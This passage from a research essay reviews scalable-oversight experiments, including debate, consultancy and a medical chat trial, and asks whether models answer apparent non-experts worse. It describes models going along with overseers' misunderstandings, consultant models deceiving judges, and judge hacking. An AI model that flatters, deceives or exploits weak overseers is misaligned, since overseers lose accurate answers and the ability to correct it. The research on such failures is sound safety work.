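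The second possibility is serious. Changing only the method raised the model's MMLU score from 57.2% to 65.6%, so the bare prompt didn't show the most the model could do. Participants often asked for explicit reasoning too, and one wrote that walking the assistant through each step could get it to the right answer.

The participants' contribution is hard to judge without knowing how many of the answers they received were right. Assuming they never rejected a right answer, they had to correct 51% of the wrong answers to score 75.4% on MMLU if half the answers they received were right. They had to correct 28% if 65.6% were right, as with the best model-alone method, and about 2% if 75% were right. They could therefore have reached the same score by judging poor answers skillfully or by copying good ones.

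A high share of right answers would not rule out the confound either. Good questioning may have raised the model's accuracy well above the exam baseline, and an expert asking in the same way might have got even better answers.

### How much the participants gave away

The paper's appendices contain two randomly chosen MMLU conversations. In one, the participant had to classify a deed provision that limits how buyers may subdivide farmland. The participant pasted in the scenario but called the deed a "will". The model ignored the slip and correctly described the provision as a restrictive covenant. After a reset, the participant asked for definitions of the answer choices, including "What's an easement?", which a property lawyer would probably not need to ask. The participant then reset again, pasted the scenario with all four choices, and got the right answer.

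In the other conversation, the participant copied a question about the sociologist Max Weber almost word for word three times, resetting in between, and added the answer choices the third time. The model then chose correctly.

In both cases the decisive message was mostly the exam writer's text, which gives little evidence about the person who pastes it. The resets had also removed any earlier sign of inexperience. Two conversations can't establish how common this was, but participants reset the conversation twice per MMLU question on average, so the model often started with no earlier messages.

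The appendices also include a case in which the model misled a participant. The question was which leadership style got the most work out of subjects in a 1939 experiment. In separate conversations, the participant asked whether it was true that the laissez-faire style did, then whether the authoritarian style did. The model called both statements false and favored democratic or participative leadership. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

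The confound could cause this kind of loss, but the participant's messages closely followed the exam's wording, so sounding like a layperson is an unlikely explanation. A psychologist who typed the same sentences might well have received the same wrong answer, but would have been better able to reject it.

QuALITY questions give the model even fewer clues about a participant's expertise. Participants were weak overseers because they lacked time, and questions about a story, such as "Did Dennis have a girlfriend?", have no professional vocabulary and sound much the same whoever asks them. If the model did treat people according to their perceived expertise, the effect should have been larger on MMLU.

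This assistant was also less likely than some later models to refuse lay people's requests, because its developers had trained it only to be helpful, without additional training to avoid harm.

#### Deference by the model

Sycophancy is the one form of user-dependent answer quality that the researchers did observe, since the model sometimes went along with MMLU participants' misunderstandings.

An expert would presumably have had fewer misunderstandings for the model to adopt, and so would have received more correct answers. But later tests of sycophancy suggest that an expert who voiced the same mistake would also have been misled. Bowman and colleagues don't report how often the model adopted a participant's misunderstanding.

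Some participants on QuALITY found it useful to build a fact they had already confirmed into their next question, as in "Tell me why Maitland was not at the party." This carried a related risk, because a deferential model might invent a reason if they were wrong about the fact.

#### What the transcripts could still show

Complete transcripts exist, and Bowman provided access to them for *Confirmation bias*. The paper reports how many messages participants sent and how often they reset the conversation, but not how often the model's answers were right.

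Someone could still grade the answers, but it wouldn't be simple because many messages asked for a definition or a background fact. A participant who asked the model about each choice separately might also never have received an overall answer.

The model's conversations with the excluded high scorer on MMLU might provide a rough comparison. They were probably recorded, because participants finished the assisted questions before starting the unaided ones on which that person stood out. If the model answered the same questions correctly more often for the high scorer than for the other four, that would be a first hint that its answers depend on the user, but someone who knows more also asks better questions, which could explain the difference.

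### Did participants simply defer?

*Confirmation bias* covers the original transcripts and a replication that Bowman and colleagues ran with a stronger model. The average number of messages participants sent per question was:

| Data | When they answered correctly | When they answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.5 | 4.5 |
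| QuALITY, replication | 4.4 | 4.6 |

On MMLU, each additional message was associated with a 7% reduction in the odds of a correct answer in the original data and a 15% reduction in the replication. In the original data, accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. On QuALITY, the number of messages was not significantly related to accuracy in either the original data or the replication.

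This is why the researchers suggest that MMLU participants may have answered the questions they could and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy would stop working as models improve, because there would be fewer questions that the person could answer and the model couldn't.

By a rough calculation, simple deference to the model could produce about the score that participants achieved with its help. Unaided participants would score 57.2% on four-choice questions if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed at the rest. If they instead copied the model on the questions they didn't know, and it was right on 57.2% of those, as with the bare exam prompt, they would score 75.6%, compared with the 75.4% they actually scored.

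The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that participants always recognized when they knew the answer, and that the model did as well on the questions they found hard as on the others. Both assumptions favor the strategy, but the model's answers in chat may have been better than its answers to the exam prompt. Still, the calculation shows that the gain on MMLU does not prove that participants could tell good arguments from bad ones.

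Deference would also have made the score more vulnerable to the confound. In this calculation, participants rely on the model for 57% of the questions, so if the model were 10 points less accurate on those, their score would fall by 5.7 points.

The voting results are also consistent with participants deferring to the model. When the four MMLU participants combined their unaided answers, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose by 8.8 points over the individual average. When they combined their assisted answers, it rose by only 2.6. People who rely on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and voting can't correct shared mistakes. On QuALITY, voting added 1.4 points to the unaided score and 9.2 to the assisted one, so assisted participants there seem to have made more varied mistakes. With only 100 questions in each condition, though, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

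Deference is a weaker explanation for QuALITY. *Confirmation bias* argues that the strategy would have been useless there, since participants couldn't read the whole text in time. That may go too far, because unaided participants got 48.6% right when guessing would have given 25%. But the same calculation gives an assisted score of 72.0%, nearly five points below the actual score. Participants could also check the model's work in a way MMLU didn't allow, by asking for a quotation and searching for it in the text. This may account for some of the difference.

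### Why were longer conversations less accurate?

Question difficulty probably explains much of the pattern on MMLU. People have little reason to ask about a question they can already answer, but they keep asking about hard ones and still often get them wrong. Even the deference account assumes something similar, that participants skip the conversation when they know the answer. The pattern therefore doesn't show that talking to the model did any harm.

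All four participants answered the same 100 assisted questions, so a better test would compare long and short conversations about the same question. The published analysis does not report this comparison. The comparison would still leave some uncertainty, because a question can be hard for one person and easy for another.

The analysis also seems to treat 399 answers from four people as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Some of the original results were only just significant (p = 0.042 for conversations longer than one message). The replication gave a much clearer result for the number of messages (p < 0.001), so the pattern itself is probably real.

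The same pattern could arise if the model's answers depended on the user. A long conversation gives the model more evidence that the participant is a novice and more of the participant's mistakes to agree with. If this made its answers worse, longer conversations would end in more errors.

This explanation remains possible, but the evidence gives little reason to prefer it. If signs of inexperience built up and harmed the answers, resetting the conversation should have helped, but participants were less accurate on the MMLU questions where they reset at least once. They presumably reset more often on hard questions, so this doesn't rule out the effect. On QuALITY, participants almost never reset, and their accuracy was no lower in longer conversations. This is weak evidence against the effect, because a conversation about a story reveals little about anyone's expertise.

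Deference and user-dependent answers are rival explanations only for this decline. Deference readily explains why assisted participants beat the model, but worse answers for non-experts don't. Both could be true if participants deferred to a model that gave them poorer answers than it would have given a specialist.

### When participants knew almost nothing

If the gain on MMLU depended on what participants already knew, it should disappear on questions they can't answer. *Confirmation bias* tested this in an experiment with 192 people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each person got four two-choice questions covering contract law, evidence law, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The model had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly.

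Participants were right 55% of the time on their own, barely above chance. After talking to the model they were right 71% of the time, which was significantly below the model's 75%. The half who had first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned analyses found no overall benefit from the arguments. An exploratory analysis found that the arguments helped on the questions the model had got wrong.

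This fits the deference account, since people with little knowledge of their own added nothing to the model's score. But the experiment differed from the original in other ways, including the model, the number of answer choices and the participants, who spent a median of about seven minutes per question. The researchers gave these participants the questioning strategies that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended, so not knowing those strategies can't explain the result.

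The confound could explain why they did worse than the model, but the interface made this less likely than in an experiment where participants have to write every message themselves. It had a button that sent the original question to the model, so anyone who used it would have received an answer to the exam writer's wording, whatever their own expertise. They could still have revealed their inexperience in later messages.

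The published numbers leave room for the effect. Participants gave 768 answers, and the model had been right on 576 of those questions when asked directly. A score of 71% means about 545 correct answers. Of these, 72 were on questions that the model had originally got wrong, so participants must have missed about 100 that it had originally got right. (A few of these may have been ties, because an answer of 50-50 didn't count as correct.)

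The researchers read all 72 of these conversations. Besides the 20 in which the model had changed to the right answer, they found 40 in which participants had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. Some participants therefore did more than defer to the model. In the other 12, some participants misclicked or misremembered, one already knew the answer, and several learned nothing useful.

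They report no similar reading of the roughly 100 losses, where worse answers would show up. Suppose the model switched to a wrong answer on 10% of the questions it had first got right, which is about how often it is known to have switched the other way. Participants would then have received right answers only about 70% of the time, and their own score of 71% would be slightly higher than that.

Even so, that wouldn't prove that the model gave non-experts worse answers. GPT-3.5's answers vary between attempts, and the researchers selected the questions by its recorded answers. Some of those were probably lucky, so the model would likely miss a few of the same questions when an expert asked them too.

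#### The same answers for everyone

The second experiment in *Confirmation bias* removes this uncertainty. Its 106 freelancers each did online research to check answers to 48 questions from the same four fields. GPT-4 had written the answers in advance, and half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking each answer.

All participants saw the same model answers, 75% of which were right. They sent no messages to the model, so it couldn't have given anyone a worse answer for seeming inexpert. Participants were still no more accurate than the model. Those without the suggested questions were right 74% of the time and those with them 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

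A team can therefore fail to improve on a model even when the confound is absent. Participants' explanations suggest that this happened because they often became more confident in a wrong answer when their research turned up nothing that contradicted it. The suggested questions weren't much help either. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

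Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to almost 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. The group is too small to show that seeing the answers lowered scores, but its average suggests that lay people with a search engine could do about as well without them.

The researchers behind *Confirmation bias* limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tested. When the paper appeared in March 2026, they also knew of no public test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than judges who just heard a leading model argue for its preferred answer.

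## Which other experiments with weak overseers are exposed to it?

An experiment is more exposed if the model can see what its overseer writes and can choose which answer to give. Experiments with free conversation, such as a large medical trial from Oxford, meet both conditions. In most debate experiments, the researchers decide which answer the model argues for, so it can't give a weak judge the wrong answer more often, though it can still fit its arguments to the judge. An experiment isn't exposed at all if everyone reads the same prewritten answers, as in the second experiment from *Confirmation bias*.

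Exposure only means that the effect could have occurred. None of these experiments is known to have measured it.

### Free conversation: the Oxford medical trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having an illness (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Each person got up to two of ten scenarios. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant.

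Three groups could talk to a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) as much as they liked and in their own words, as Bowman and colleagues' participants could. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Doctors supplied the correct courses of action and the lists of relevant conditions.

The trial has the same three layers as a sandwiching experiment, but it isn't a full one because it tested no oversight method. Its chat groups resemble the ordinary chat that researchers often use as a baseline for oversight methods.

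When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than those of participants using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while participants with a model did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

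The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which helps to separate what the models told participants from what participants did with it. The percentages of cases in which each model named at least one were as follows:

| Model | Given the whole scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 |

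#### How much of the gap could be due to worse answers?

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they had the whole scenario. Models failing to mention relevant conditions to lay people could account for at most those 26 points.

At least another 34 points disappeared between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than someone picking from the suggestions at random.

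Better answers from the models would have closed only part of the gap. At most about half of the participants whose model named a relevant condition listed one themselves. If the models had named one 94.9% of the time and the same proportion of participants had listed it, the participants' score would have risen from about 34% to about 48%. This assumes the models presented the right condition as clearly to participants as they would have to a doctor. If they were vaguer with people who sounded like patients, the confound could have lowered the score by more.

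A more ordinary explanation even for the 26 points is that participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, but the other nine (30% of the conversations) apparently never did.

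The models failed to name a relevant condition in 31% of all conversations, so omissions could account for nearly all of these failures. But 30 conversations are too few for a firm estimate, and the researchers don't report whether the incomplete conversations were the ones that failed.

The models were clearly partly at fault. In two conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single unimportant term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". These look like ordinary comprehension errors, and nothing suggests that a doctor who typed the same message would have avoided them.

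In one case, two people described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. The difference in advice, which Bean and colleagues present as inconsistency, could be due to that detail or to chance. Perceived expertise is unlikely to explain it, since both people wrote as patients.

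#### Why the trial can't settle the question

Everyone in the trial wrote as a patient, and no doctor sent the models the same descriptions, so there is nothing to compare the answers with. The test of the models alone can't serve as the comparison because it differed from the conversations in several ways at once. In that test, the models received the full scenario in text that doctors had edited and were explicitly asked to name all relevant conditions. Participants wrote their own summaries and sometimes asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?"

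The conversations are public, and the researchers asked participants about their education, English fluency and medical expertise. Someone could check whether the models named relevant conditions more often for participants with more medical expertise. But those participants probably also described their symptoms better.

#### Simulated patients

The researchers repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations. They told it that it had no medical knowledge, and that it should put the scenario into lay language and keep its messages fairly short. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time.

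The GPT-4o patients did much better than people at naming conditions, but still 34 points worse than the models alone. GPT-4o was unlikely to have trouble understanding the advice, so the loss may have come from lay wording, from details missing from the short messages, or from models answering apparent lay people less well. The scores are for the patients' final answers, so they don't show where the loss occurred.

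Simulated patients also poorly predicted how real people behaved. With a given model and scenario, they usually chose the right course of action either every time or never. They named relevant conditions more often in some scenarios than in others, but those were not the scenarios in which real people did so more often.

### Structured questions: software requirements

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* is exposed in a different way, because overseers mostly choose from options the model gives them. Nearly all of its non-experts were simulated. In 37 website projects, DeepSeek-R1 played an entrepreneur who couldn't code. One hired person also worked through ten cases.

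The supervised model splits each project into parts and asks the overseer about them one by one. The overseer picks or ranks options, or replies "DontKnow" or "DontCare", and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. The model then writes a requirements document, and another model scores it against a hidden document describing what the user wanted. With GPT-5, this method scored 0.67 out of 1, compared with 0.50 for free-form chat.

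An overseer who only picks options reveals little about their expertise through vocabulary or spelling, but picking "DontKnow" or low confidence plainly admits inexperience. The researchers told the model to explain further after a "DontKnow" and to offer "stronger guidance and more explanation" when confidence was low.

Treating unsure users differently is therefore part of the method. Explanations may improve the result by helping people choose what they want, but stronger guidance may worsen it by leading them to accept what the model prefers. In one session, the human participant chose the "recommended" option for two of three questions, and the finished document left out two features that the hidden document required, programmatic access and a command-line tool. One session isn't enough to tell whether the recommendations caused the omissions.

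The free-form chat condition dropped the method's dialogue strategy, so some of the measured gain may come from telling the model how to handle an unsure user. That share was probably modest, because a version that kept the easier questions but removed the system for carrying preferences from one part of the project to the next scored only 4.7% higher than free-form chat on core functions.

The experiment also can't show whether the model would have treated experts better, because its "expert" only evaluated the finished document and nobody with software expertise answered the model's questions.

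The simulated users add another uncertainty, because DeepSeek-R1 had the full hidden document and only pretended not to understand technical matters. The researchers chose it partly because GPT-5 and Claude didn't answer "DontKnow" or "DontCare" as the part required. Its choices matched human annotators' answers 68% of the time, close to the annotators' 72% agreement with each other. This is decent evidence about which option a non-expert would pick, but it doesn't show what a real person might reveal in their own words.

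#### Training on the overseer's replies

The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask the questions, using only simulated non-experts' replies as feedback. Its reward was higher when fewer replies were "DontCare". The average document score rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536.

Training covered only the product overview and core functions, and the gain did not extend to the whole document. In the setup used for training, scores fell from 0.539 to 0.522 for non-functional requirements, such as speed and security, and from 0.524 to 0.496 for business rules. Both scores stayed about the same or improved when GPT-5 wrote the documents. The drops are small, but they illustrate the risk that a model trained on weak overseers' feedback will learn to ask about what non-experts care about and neglect what the finished product needs.

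### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, and researchers usually assign the wrong one half the time. The advisers may be people or models. In the best-known experiments, the questions are about a long story that the advisers can read and the judge can't.

Assigning the answers removes the most obvious form of the confound, which is that a model may give lay people fewer right answers in ordinary conversation. In consultancy, the share of right answers is always 50%, and in debate every judge hears a case for both answers. Only the quality of the argument can depend on the judge, including which evidence the adviser quotes and what it leaves out. In the formula for team accuracy, q is fixed, but the acceptance and detection rates can still change.

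*Confirmation bias* used open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it chooses. That format does not protect against this confound if participants can write to the model, because the model may choose different answers for different people.

#### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used both human advisers and GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used only models as advisers. They ran some debates in which the human judge could comment after each round, and others, called static, in which the judge only read a finished transcript. The formats gave the advisers very different chances to react to the judge:

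| Experiment | When the advisers wrote | What they could learn about the judge | How they were fitted to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, debate | After the judge's opening comments, then in turns | The judge's comments and current probability for each answer | A leaderboard rewarded human advisers for raising the judge's final probability; GPT-4 had only a prompt |
| Khan and colleagues, interactive debate | First round before the judge spoke, later rounds afterwards | The judge's comments | A model chose the most persuasive of several drafts |
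| Khan and colleagues, static debate | Before the human judge saw anything | Nothing about that person | Same selection |
| Khan and colleagues, static consultancy | In reply to questions from GPT-4-Turbo, before the human judge saw anything | Nothing about that person | Same selection |

Michael and colleagues' format was the most exposed, since advisers knew what the judge believed before they wrote anything, and human advisers took advantage of this. When the researchers analyzed the causes of wrong verdicts, they found that the dishonest adviser had played to one of the judge's mistaken intuitions in 29% of wrong debate verdicts and 24% of wrong consultancy verdicts. Those are only about six or seven cases of each kind, but they show that an adviser can fit an argument to a weak judge even when the researchers have chosen which answer the adviser defends.

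GPT-4 was much worse than humans at deceiving judges. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time when they were human and 13% of the time when they were GPT-4. Judges were actually less accurate when GPT-4 argued for the right answer (74%) than when it argued for the wrong one (87%). With human advisers, judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy, but with GPT-4 there was no detectable difference (78% and 80%). The confound therefore probably had little effect on the GPT-4 results, but a more persuasive model could deceive judges more often with the same information about them.

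Khan and colleagues come closest to testing whether it matters that debaters can react to a human judge. Judges were equally accurate in static debates and in interactive ones, where they could comment. If debaters had used those comments to mislead the judges, accuracy should have been lower in the interactive debates. But judges could also use their comments to steer the debate toward what they were unsure about, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

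The advantage of debate over consultancy doesn't seem to depend on advisers adapting to the judge either. With the most persuasive advisers, human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Debate was also significantly better when judges only read finished transcripts (p = 0.001), which advisers couldn't have adapted to those judges.

Those transcripts were still tailored to weak judges in general. For each argument, the adviser model wrote up to 16 drafts, and GPT-4-Turbo chose the one most likely to persuade. Like the judges, GPT-4-Turbo couldn't see the story, so it stood in for an uninformed judge. In tests with model judges, this selection made verdicts more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. A consultant's most persuasive draft can mislead a judge who has no way to check it, but in debate an opponent can point out its errors.

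In debate, the improvement also appeared when the judge was a different model from the one that chose the drafts, so it did not come only from selecting arguments that suited one judge's quirks.

Results from these story questions may not carry over to law or medicine, where a lay judge's questions about a contract or a drug trial could reveal much more about what the judge doesn't understand.

Kenton et al. (2024) extended this work to weaker models as judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes their findings and those of Michael et al. and Khan et al. as showing that judges are less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant has the wrong answer half the time.

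#### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) varied what the debaters knew about the judge, but only for model judges. Some of these judges had human personas that the debaters knew about, some had personas hidden from the debaters, and some had none. Comparing the known and hidden personas shows whether the debaters' knowledge of the judge changes the verdict. Human judges took part only in the version without personalization, where they were right about 70% of the time.

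Debate was more accurate than consultancy for every type of judge, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on whether the advisers know the judge's persona. This doesn't test the confound, though, because a persona can describe someone's background and beliefs without making them seem like a non-expert, and a model playing a persona may react to arguments differently from a person.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reported experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries that require specialist knowledge. It found that debate helped human judges correct themselves but didn't help weaker models.

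The researchers designed the task so that judges were unlikely to know the answers already, and argue that they can therefore attribute any improvement directly to debate. This deals with prior knowledge, but debaters could still fit their arguments to the judge. How much this matters depends on what the debaters can see. If judges can comment, they have more chances to reveal their ignorance on specialist subjects than on stories. The paper warns that advanced models may learn to exploit people's beliefs and biases, which it calls judge hacking.

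### Weaker models as overseers

Because recruiting people and running them through a protocol takes weeks, some researchers use a weaker model as the overseer, an approach known as artificial sandwiching. The confound can arise there too, but only if something indicates to the stronger model that its overseer is weak.

A weak model may not seem weak, because even a small chatbot writes fluent, correctly spelled English and uses technical terms that it can't apply reliably. A stronger model that judged it by its wording might take it for an educated user. The experiment would then miss any penalty that a human novice would suffer, and a protocol could look better than it would with people.

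The stronger model's instructions may also describe the overseer as less capable, or the overseer's questions may reveal confusion. Researchers can also tell the weak model to write like a layperson, as Bean and colleagues did with their simulated patients. The overseer then appears to be a novice, although it may know a great deal. In their study, GPT-4o played a patient without medical knowledge, but it named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when the researchers gave it the whole scenario and asked directly.

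A judge can also be weak only because it lacks information. In some of Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-Turbo was both judge and debater, and the judge's only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. The judge was right about 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy. These figures measure how well a judge copes with missing information, so they are little evidence of how a model treats someone who understands less than it does.

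#### When the overseer's verdict becomes a reward

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker model scores a stronger model's answers. This judge sees either the answer alone, a consultancy or a debate. If the judge sees only a finished answer, the stronger model cannot react to the judge during scoring.

That protection may not last once researchers use the scores for training, as intended. The stronger model would then learn which answers this judge rewards, even without exchanging messages with it. Wen and colleagues studied the same risk using a stand-in for human ratings. As in their study, the model would treat weak judges differently only if it could also recognize them.

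How much a model gains by being truthful can depend on the judge's ability. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) found that debate made truthfulness more attractive as judges became more capable, while consultancy did not. If debaters could tell that a judge was weak, they would have less incentive to be truthful. An experiment that used the same weak judge throughout would not reveal whether they behaved differently with a stronger one.

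The benchmark also varied whether the judge or the consultant spoke first. The order made little difference to two of its three scores compared with the gap between consultancy and debate. This is some evidence that letting the judge speak first isn't very harmful in itself, at least if the judge's message reveals little.

#### Misbehavior that researchers add

Two models from the same family may differ in ability but have similar aims. The weaker model could then do best by copying the stronger model's answers, in which case the experiment would not test oversight. Researchers often avoid this by telling the stronger model to argue for a wrong answer, as in consultancy and debate.

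Instructing the model to defend a wrong answer tests the overseer harder, but it also replaces the behavior that would cause the confound. A model told to defend a wrong answer will defend it to novices and experts alike, so its answer doesn't show whether it would have told the novice the truth if it could choose.

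## Which experimental designs control for it?

Researchers can give every participant the same answers from the model, hide participants' inexperience from the model, or measure how the model reacted to them. The choice depends on what they want to estimate. No published oversight experiment seems to have deliberately varied how expert its participants looked to the model, but researchers have used most of these techniques for other purposes.

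### What should the experiment estimate?

Take the earlier example of a protocol that raises participants' detection rate from 0.4 to 0.6 but also makes them sound like novices, so that the accuracy of the answers they receive (q) falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The two kinds of judgment and the two sets of answers combine in four ways:

| Team accuracy | Answers from ordinary chat (q = 0.80) | Answers under the protocol (q = 0.70) |
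|---|---|---|
| Judgment in ordinary chat | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Judgment under the protocol | 0.84 | 0.81 |

A randomized experiment would compare 0.80 with 0.81. The 1-point difference is the protocol's total effect, including the model's reaction to how participants write.

The other quantity is the protocol's effect when the model's answers stay the same. Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines it as

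CDE(m) = E{Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)}

Here Y(1, m) and Y(0, m) are the results with and without the protocol when the answers are fixed at m, and E is the average over participants.

Each choice of m has its own controlled direct effect, as *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) points out, so researchers need to say which answers they fixed. In the example, the protocol adds 4 points with the answers from ordinary chat and 6 points with the worse answers.

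According to *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019), subtracting this effect from the total usually doesn't give a meaningful indirect effect, which here would be the model's reaction. For example, if the researchers had fixed the answers at an expert's level of q = 0.90, the protocol would have added 2 points. Subtracting those from the total would leave −1, which isn't the effect of any change in the table.

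The subtraction does work for what *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls a natural direct effect, where the answers stay as they would have been without the protocol. The total effect of 1 point in the example is then the sum of +4 from better judgment and −3 from worse answers.

#### Should the model's reaction count?

The argument for removing the model's reaction to weak overseers is that it obscures what participants contributed. Researchers who saw a gain of 1 point would probably drop this protocol, even though it made people much better at catching errors. Their result would also be out of date as soon as the developer trained the model to treat everyone alike.

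One reason to keep this effect in an experiment is that the model may also treat future overseers as weak, however qualified they are by human standards. If the model then gives them worse answers, an estimate made with good fixed answers would be too optimistic.

One weakness of this second argument is that a chatbot's reaction to a layperson's vocabulary today may be a poor guide to how a far more capable model would react to a specialist. Including that reaction in the estimate therefore doesn't guarantee that the estimate will apply to the later case. The total effect is the better measure of whether a method works with a particular model, but claims about people's judgment require holding the model's answers fixed.

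### Why "confound" is not quite the right word

Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of two things. For example, question difficulty affects both whether the model is right and whether the participant is.

A participant's skill affects their wording, which affects how expert the model takes them to be and therefore how it answers. The model's reaction is thus a mediator, a step on the path from skill to score. If researchers want to measure how much better experts do with a model than novices, the reaction is part of the result. It acts as a confound only when they want to measure how much better experts judge what a model tells them, because it is then a rival explanation for the gap in scores.

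Comparing only conversations in which the model answered correctly is not a reliable way to control for its reaction to weak overseers. If the model does worse for novices, the questions it still gets right for them will tend to be easier than those it gets right for experts, which would make novices look better than they are. Holding the model's answers constant across both groups avoids this problem.

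### Scoring every answer that participants receive

Graders read each transcript and mark the model's first and last answers as right, wrong or absent. Combining these marks with the participants' final choices gives the accuracy of the answers participants received, the acceptance rate and the detection rate.

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, did much of this for conversations about 396 exam questions on mathematics, physics and moral scenarios. They first put each question to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B 50 times without a participant. They then looked at conversations in which the participant answered wrongly even though the same model had got the question right all 50 times on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%.

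Most of these participants therefore never had a right answer to accept. In 69% of the cases, their first real message was not a close copy of the question, and many had left out something essential. That points to omissions more than to perceived expertise. (The 36% is also not an estimate of q, because it covers only conversations that ended badly.)

Scoring can also change who gets credit for a right answer. When participants correctly answered questions that GPT-4o almost never got right alone, the model had given them the answer in 49% of cases.

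For multiple-choice questions the main cost is reading time, since graders can use the answer key. Open-ended medical or legal advice would need expert graders. There are two likely sources of error:

- Refusals and vague replies are neither right nor wrong. Researchers should report them separately, along with how often participants went on to answer correctly.
- A grader who knows what the participant chose may read an ambiguous reply as supporting that choice. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the grader and gave it the participant's final answer. It would be safer to withhold that.

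Scoring also doesn't explain why the answers were poor, because there is no record of what an expert would have received.

### Rerunning the baseline on participants' own messages

A model-alone baseline is more useful if it resembles the assisted conversations. When Chang and colleagues let the models answer in free text instead of with a single letter, the average gap between model-alone and assisted accuracy fell from 21 percentage points to 10.

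The baseline should also use the participants' questions. Bowman and colleagues ran theirs on the full question sets, while participants answered random samples of 100, so some of the difference between the two scores could come from which questions were sampled.

Next, the researchers paste a participant's first message into a new conversation with the model and collect several replies, using the same settings as in the experiment. For later messages, they restore the original conversation up to that point and collect only the next reply. Rerunning the whole conversation would quickly fail, because a participant's third message might object to something the model didn't say in the rerun.

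Comparing these replies with the replies to the original question shows how much participants' messages changed accuracy. Repeating the original question separates that effect from chance. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, for example, repetition would have shown how often GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer without any participant.

Reruns cost little, but researchers should do them during the experiment because the developer may later change or withdraw the model. They should also avoid lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's replies vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns that doing so can change the average score as well as the spread.

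The comparison can't separate missing facts from apparent inexperience.

### Rewriting messages into a neutral register

To separate the effects of a message's style and its facts, researchers can have a second model rewrite each message in plain, correct English without changing the facts. They then send the original and the rewrite to the model under study and compare the answers. They can also have messages rewritten live, so that the model under study sees only the rewrites.

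The live version resembles a double-blind drug trial. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes such trials as a way to isolate a drug's chemical effect from the effect of patients' and doctors' expectations. This works without measuring anyone's expectations, as long as the drug doesn't reveal who received it. Blinding a model has the same weakness, because a question like "What's an easement?" reveals the asker's inexperience however well someone rewrites it.

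The rewriter must not improve the message. The prompt in *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how people write to chatbots, tells the rewriting model not to "add or infer anything not in the original message". The rewriter must also keep mistakes, because correcting a participant's false belief would remove any sycophancy that belief might cause. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) has a suitable rule for rewriting medical answers. A rewrite of a wrong answer fails if it corrects the error or softens it with a hedge.

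Someone then has to check that the rewritten prompts still ask for the same task. For *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender-associated language in prompts, three raters compared 60 rewritten prompts with the originals and scored how well each preserved the task, from 1 to 5. An oversight experiment needs a stricter test, because raters could accept "womb cancer" and "uterine carcinosarcoma" as the same task even though only the second names the specific cancer. Raters should list the facts in each version and reject any pair whose facts differ.

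#### When rewriting makes little difference

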